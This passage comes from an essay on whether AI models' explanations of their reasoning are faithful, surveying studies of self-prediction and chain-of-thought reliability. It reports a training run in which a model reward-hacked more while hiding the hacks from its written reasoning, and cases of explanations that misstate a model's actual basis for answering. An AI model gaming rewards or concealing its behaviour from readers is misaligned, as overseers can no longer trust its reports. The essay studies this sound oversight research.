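Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In a typical pair, the model judged from a short description whether a patient had heart disease, and the altered question changed one or two details. Every model's explanations helped five predictors guess its answer to the altered question, with gains between 11% and 36.5%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue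 into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer. The difference was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, but it suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

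The latest results, from August 2026, are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in responses to prompts taken mostly from real conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

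Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such changes would alter their own behaviour. The models improved a lot, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But a second model, trained on the same data about the first, predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the results showed no sign of self-knowledge. Training models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

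This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues. They compared explanations that models write without special training, while Karvonen and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in the predictions of two small trained models. The kind of question also matters. Karvonen and colleagues note that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 on more general questions.

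Neither team tested explanations of proofs, and applying the method to them would need some care. If a model is good at mathematics, anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict what the model will say. Someone who knows that Zagier's map has two fixed points for 21 doesn't need the explanation to predict that the model will answer "two". A₀ is then close to 1, so the explanation can barely improve the predictions.

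Questions with more than one good answer would better test whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model proves that n² + 3n is even by factoring it as n(n + 3), and says it chose this method because the two factors differ by an odd number. A reader would then expect it to factor n² + 5n in the same way instead of treating even and odd n separately. Even a correct prediction wouldn't prove that the explanation was faithful, because Claude's unfaithful explanation that it adds by carrying the one still correctly predicts every sum it gets right.

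### Penalizing what the model writes

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an example involving reward hacking, which means earning credit on a task by a trick instead of doing it as intended. The example comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

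According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change.

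The 61% drop is in the use of certain words, not in the number of hacks the model openly mentioned. If hacks became 26% more common and the share that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, then the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%, and the number of hacks it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

Anyone who judged this model by reading its reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. The same could happen with proofs. Suppose a grader deducts marks whenever a model's reasoning admits that it checked only one case. The model can avoid the penalty by finding a proof, but it is much easier to leave out the admission and write that it has examined the constraints carefully. Nothing suggests that Claude's Putnam answer came about this way, but such a penalty would encourage more answers like it.

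Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues draw the related lesson that written reasoning is more useful to readers for rejecting bad answers than for confirming good ones. If a model writes that it made a leap, it almost certainly did, but it may also have made leaps it didn't mention.

### How well mathematicians report their own discoveries

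Defenders of the models can reply that human mathematicians also misreport how they found their proofs, and that published proofs leave out the search behind them. There is good evidence that people misreport how they solve problems. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When Maier set a cord swinging by brushing against it as if by accident, many people soon thought of this solution, but most of them didn't mention the hint when he asked how they got the idea.

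Someone can understand a proof without being able to describe accurately how they found it. If Zagier misremembered how he came up with his map, that wouldn't show he didn't understand it. Mathematicians don't usually present a published proof as a record of how they found it, so leaving out the false starts isn't dishonest.

The reply is not a good defense of the Putnam answers. A published proof can omit the search and still contain a complete argument, but Claude's answer had no argument for n ≥ 2. It would be a bad proof even if Claude had described its own reasoning perfectly.

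The fact that people's reports are unreliable is no reason to trust a model's. We know from long experience which abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain why McKay counted the same set twice, for example, can probably also use the idea on another problem. Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest that we can't yet assume this about a model. Another difference, which Arcuschin and colleagues point out, is that a developer can have a model generate thousands of solutions and select the one that looks best. That solution may be the one whose mistakes are hardest to see.

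Models have one advantage over human subjects. Researchers can give a model the same problem thousands of times, with and without a hint, and compare its behavior with its explanations. Maier could tell that the hint mattered because people who had been stuck began to find the solution soon after he gave it, but he couldn't have the same person try the problem again as if they had never seen the hint.
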